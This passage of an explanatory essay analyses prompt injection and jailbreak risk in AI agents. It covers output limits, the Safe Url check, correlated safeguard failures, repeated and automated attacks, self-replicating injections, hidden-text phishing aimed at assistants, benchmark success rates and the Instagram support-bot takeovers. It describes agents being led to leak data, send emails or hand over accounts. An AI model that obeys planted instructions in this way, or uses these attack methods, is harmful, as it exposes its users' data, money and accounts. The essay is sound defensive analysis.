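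The post's main example is a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Customers may threaten the worker or lie, such as by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived. The employer provides rules but expects that someone will eventually get around them, so the software limits how much any one customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails. If the limit is $100, even a brilliant liar can get no more than that. The employer can therefore calculate the most it could lose to each customer without knowing how easily the worker is persuaded, and the same is true if the worker is a language model.

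OpenAI decides where such limits belong by looking for sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so an agent that reads strangers' emails but can't send anything out can't be made to leak the mailbox. A planted instruction may still spoil its summary. If an agent needs both a source and a sink, the designer can put a check between them.

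ChatGPT has such a check, called Safe Url. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it sees try to get the assistant to send private information from a conversation to an outsider, and most fail because the model refuses. When an attack does convince the model, Safe Url is meant to detect that the assistant is about to send out information it learned in the conversation. Even opening a link can do this, since a web address can contain information. Safe Url then either shows the user the information and asks for permission to send it, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

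Safe Url does something easier than filtering incoming text, because it only has to recognize where information came from and where it is going. OpenAI says that text filters usually miss well-developed attacks, since detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. But OpenAI gives no figures for how often Safe Url fails, and Safe Url only protects against leaks of information from the conversation. An attacker might still get an agent to delete files or, as OpenAI's own automated attacker once did, email the user's resignation to the boss. When Safe Url asks for permission, it also relies on the user's vigilance again, which a site-bound login key does not.

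### When several layers fail together

Since each safeguard misses something, the usual advice is defense in depth. The arithmetic looks very encouraging. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 attacks, ten get through. But if the attacks that pass the first layer are exactly the ones that also pass the other two, then 1,000 get through, and the extra layers have added nothing. To get the true figure, we need to know how often the second layer misses attacks that have already passed the first, and how often the third misses what is left. If those rates are 50% and 80%, for example, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. That is 40 times the figure for independent layers.

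Phishing exercises show that failures can cluster in particular people. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between employees, and repeat clicking was more common when successive emails used similar persuasion techniques. The study measured repeated failures by the same person, but separate safeguards can also fail together, because two checks that share a weakness tend to fail on the same attack.

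This is a particular worry for language models because their safeguards are often language models too. Schulhoff notes that this is usually true of guardrails, the commercial products that screen a model's inputs and outputs. An attack that misleads the main model may well mislead a similar model checking it, though how often depends on the two models. Cloudflare's layers were of different kinds. A message that fools an employee has no effect on a cryptographic key, and the company says that if anyone had installed the remote-control software offered by the fake page, separate security software would have stopped it. Similarly, a spending limit or a check like Safe Url adds more to a model's defenses than a second model asked to look for the same tricks.

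### What remains against jailbreaks

Limits on actions help much less against jailbreaks. When a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the answer itself is harmful and goes straight to the attacker, so capping refunds or blocking messages to outsiders wouldn't help. Limits on actions still matter when a user jailbreaks an agent, because an agent confined to a closed test environment can't attack other people's computers.

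The company that runs the model controls most of the remaining layers of defense against harmful answers. It can train the model to refuse, use separate classifiers to screen requests and block answers, and suspend accounts that keep trying. It can also restrict the model's most dangerous capabilities to customers whose identity it has checked. The first two layers depend on recognizing harmful content, so they may well fail together. Suspending accounts is a different kind of safeguard, but AOL's experience suggests that it achieves little if attackers can easily open new ones. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, users can run it without the classifiers or account checks, leaving only the safeguards trained into the model.

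Schulhoff thinks a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can do almost nothing about this, because a determined user could go to the original model or download a free one. But he also argues that stopping a model from giving out weapons information is easier than defending an agent. A developer can train a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but an email agent has to send some emails and not others.

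## Where the comparison fails: copies, repeated attempts and automated attacks

A model and an employee who were equally easy to fool would still differ in how easy they are to attack. An attacker can make hundreds of attempts on a model without the earlier ones making it more likely to refuse, and can practice on another copy first. But the company that runs the model can also defend it in ways that no employer can defend its staff.

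### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a model has a 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Mitnick called Motorola repeatedly too, but each call could have made somebody suspicious. So suppose that each failure also has a 20% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01 and sets off the alarm with probability 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is

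0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. Halving the success rate of each attempt, with no alarm, would only bring the 63% down to 39%. An alarm triggered by just 2% of failures would bring it down to 32%. A company may therefore gain more from noticing failed attacks than from making its model harder to fool.

In an office, the alarm often comes from an employee who remembers an odd call and mentions it to a colleague. A fresh conversation with a model normally contains nothing about earlier attempts, so the company running the model has to detect them by monitoring accounts. But if an attacker has a 5% chance of success with each account, opening 20 accounts brings the overall chance back to about 63%.

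These sums assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. Against one of Anthropic's other models, Claude Sonnet 5, about 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 18 tasks. It did so in seven, because the successes were concentrated in a few weak spots. Repetition therefore helps an attacker less than the simple formula suggests, though seven out of 40 is still a lot when 99.7% of attempts fail.

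Repetition helps jailbreakers most, because they see every refusal and can adjust. Someone who plants an instruction in an email to a stranger's AI agent usually learns nothing from a failure, so they have a reason to practice somewhere else first.

### Copies

If each of a company's 1,000 employees has an independent 5% chance of falling for a phishing email, an email sent to all of them will fool about 50, and rarely fewer than 35 or more than 65. If the targets are instead 1,000 copies of one model with exactly the same weaknesses, any message fools either all of them or none. If one message in 20 works, the average number fooled per message is still 50.

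The averages stay equal only while the attacker sends messages without testing them first. Anyone with access to the same model can test messages on their own copy until one works, which takes about 20 tries on average, and then send only that message and fool all 1,000 copies. A scammer can't find one message that fools everyone. Even with the fake vacation policy in the San Diego hospital study, about 70% of the staff didn't click.

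Anthropic warns that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, "compromises every agent that summarizes it." This is the extreme case, because copies of a model don't always respond the same way. A model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, so it may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time. OpenAI reports that an email about staff restructuring worked in 50% of tests, so under the same conditions it would work on about 500 agents out of 1,000. Agents built on one model also have different instructions, tools and users, which makes a rehearsal on the attacker's own account less informative. Even so, 500 is ten times the number of employees fooled in the example.

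Shared weaknesses could also let an attack spread by itself. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its automated attacker had found prompt injections that copy themselves. Agents in a simulation wrote the injection into emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm and saw no effects outside the simulation. An employee who has been conned may also forward a bad email, but the next person to read it has different habits, while the next agent may be a copy of the one just fooled.

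### Automated attackers

AOHell automated the sending of a con that a person had written, and OpenAI has since automated the writing as well. In December 2025 OpenAI described a language model that it had trained to attack the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to success. The model could submit a draft attack to a simulator, receive a record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted, and revise the draft several times before settling on a final version. It learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in reports from outsiders.

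OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that had succeeded against it, a method called adversarial training, and gave the new version to every Atlas user. A later attacker, GPT-Red, trains alongside a group of defending models, so both sides face opponents that keep improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red, failed its hardest test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

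Developers can train a model on thousands of attacks, read its reasoning after each one, and then replace every copy with the retrained model. A hospital can't do this with its staff, and the phishing training in San Diego reduced clicks by 1.7 percentage points. In this respect, the comparison with employees makes models look harder to protect than they are.

But a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original papers for most of these defenses reported that almost no attacks succeeded. OpenAI's own attacker may also miss attacks that an outsider with different ideas would try.

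Outsiders can build automated attackers too. OpenAI has an advantage over them because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which it hides from users, and can afford a great deal of computing. That advantage disappears for models that anyone can download. An attacker can study the exact model they are targeting in private, with no account for anyone to monitor, and the developer can't retrain the copies that people already have.

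Logs are another advantage when a model runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI uses the techniques it sees from real attackers in its training. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, notes that the company can watch its entire user base for new attacks, so each should work only for a short time. He adds that this does little to help the first victims.

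### Text that people never see

Some attacks on models would not work on a person, because the person would never see them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. An attachment exposed the recipient to malware or the theft of login details, while hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

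The two halves work together, because a recipient who would have ignored the email might open it on their own assistant's advice. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to its summary, which changed a supplier's payment details. An employee who then wires the money has been conned, but the attacker never had to write anything that would convince a person directly.

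Hiding text from readers is an old trick. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks that used harmless hidden text to make emails look innocent to security scanners. Hidden text can make a scanner misjudge an email, but the scanner won't follow instructions in that text, whereas an AI assistant might.

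Part of this weakness can be patched. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before an email reaches the assistant. If a company did that perfectly, attackers would have to put their instructions where the recipient could also read them. But removing hidden text would not stop a plausible request in plain view, like the ones that got passwords and customer data out of the agent in Varonis's test.

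### Current success rates

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which it built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The table gives Anthropic's September 2026 figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

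| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | | | 9.2% |
| Most of the other developers' models | | | 24% to 53% |

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's extra protections against prompt injection. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

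The best model's rates are very low, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security. In another test Anthropic reports, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker on the same 40 coding tasks it would be tested on. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of this attacker's attempts succeeded, and it got through at least once in 38 of the 40 tasks. When Anthropic added probes, which check what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the success rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still got through in 36 tasks. Real attackers would rarely know the exact task or get 200 attempts at it unnoticed, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of real attacks.

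In the test without probes, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that looks for dangerous hacking requests and can pass them to the older model. It passed on about 64% of the requests in this test. This safeguard against malicious users had made the agent easier for a third party to hijack. Calculations about layered safeguards can allow for several failing together, but here one safeguard weakened another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

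*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second figure comes from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The tests differ too much to rank GPT-6 Sol against the Claude models. But at a failure rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts if the attempts were independent. Willison has long argued that 99% is a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will look for the other 1%. That standard is right for an agent that can empty a bank account, but too harsh for one whose worst mistake would do little harm and whose operator notices repeated attacks.

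### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta had built for locked-out users. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on April 17 and which Meta discovered on May 31. The true number may be smaller. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone) that someone had probably entered after a password reset through the tool. In some cases, that person may have been the account's owner.

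404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports hackers' claims that they asked the assistant to connect someone else's account to a new email address, and that it did. The accounts taken over around that time included the Obama White House's. If the hackers' story is complete, the assistant resembles the Motorola employees who gave Mitnick their pass codes, since it had a power that the attackers lacked and used it on their word alone. But the attackers needed almost no pretext. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and blames Meta for building a support bot that could hand over an account in one step.

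Meta gave the Attorney General a different explanation. It said the assistant had "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path sent password reset links to strangers, because the code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. If so, nobody tricked the model. It was like a clerk who correctly passes a form to a back office that fails to check the signature. Programmers can fix such a bug completely by comparing two email addresses, so the case would not be evidence that models are gullible or unpatchable. It would be a warning about the ordinary software around a model, which is supposed to prevent harm when the model fails.

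The two versions are compatible, because the hackers described what they typed and Meta described what its software did next. To decide which one explains what happened, we would need to know whether the assistant could have bypassed a working check. Meta says the system should have rejected an unknown address, which suggests that the assistant couldn't have. But Meta had an interest in defending the assistant, since it had announced only in March that AI support would be able to reset passwords.

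Either way, the attack benefited from repetition and copying. The attackers took over up to 460 accounts a day for 44 days before Meta noticed. Human clerks using the same faulty software would also have sent out the links, but with so many requests, one of them might have questioned why the Obama White House had a new email address. Once Meta noticed, it switched off the assistant everywhere and canceled all the links. A new password alone did not get the attackers into accounts with two-factor authentication.
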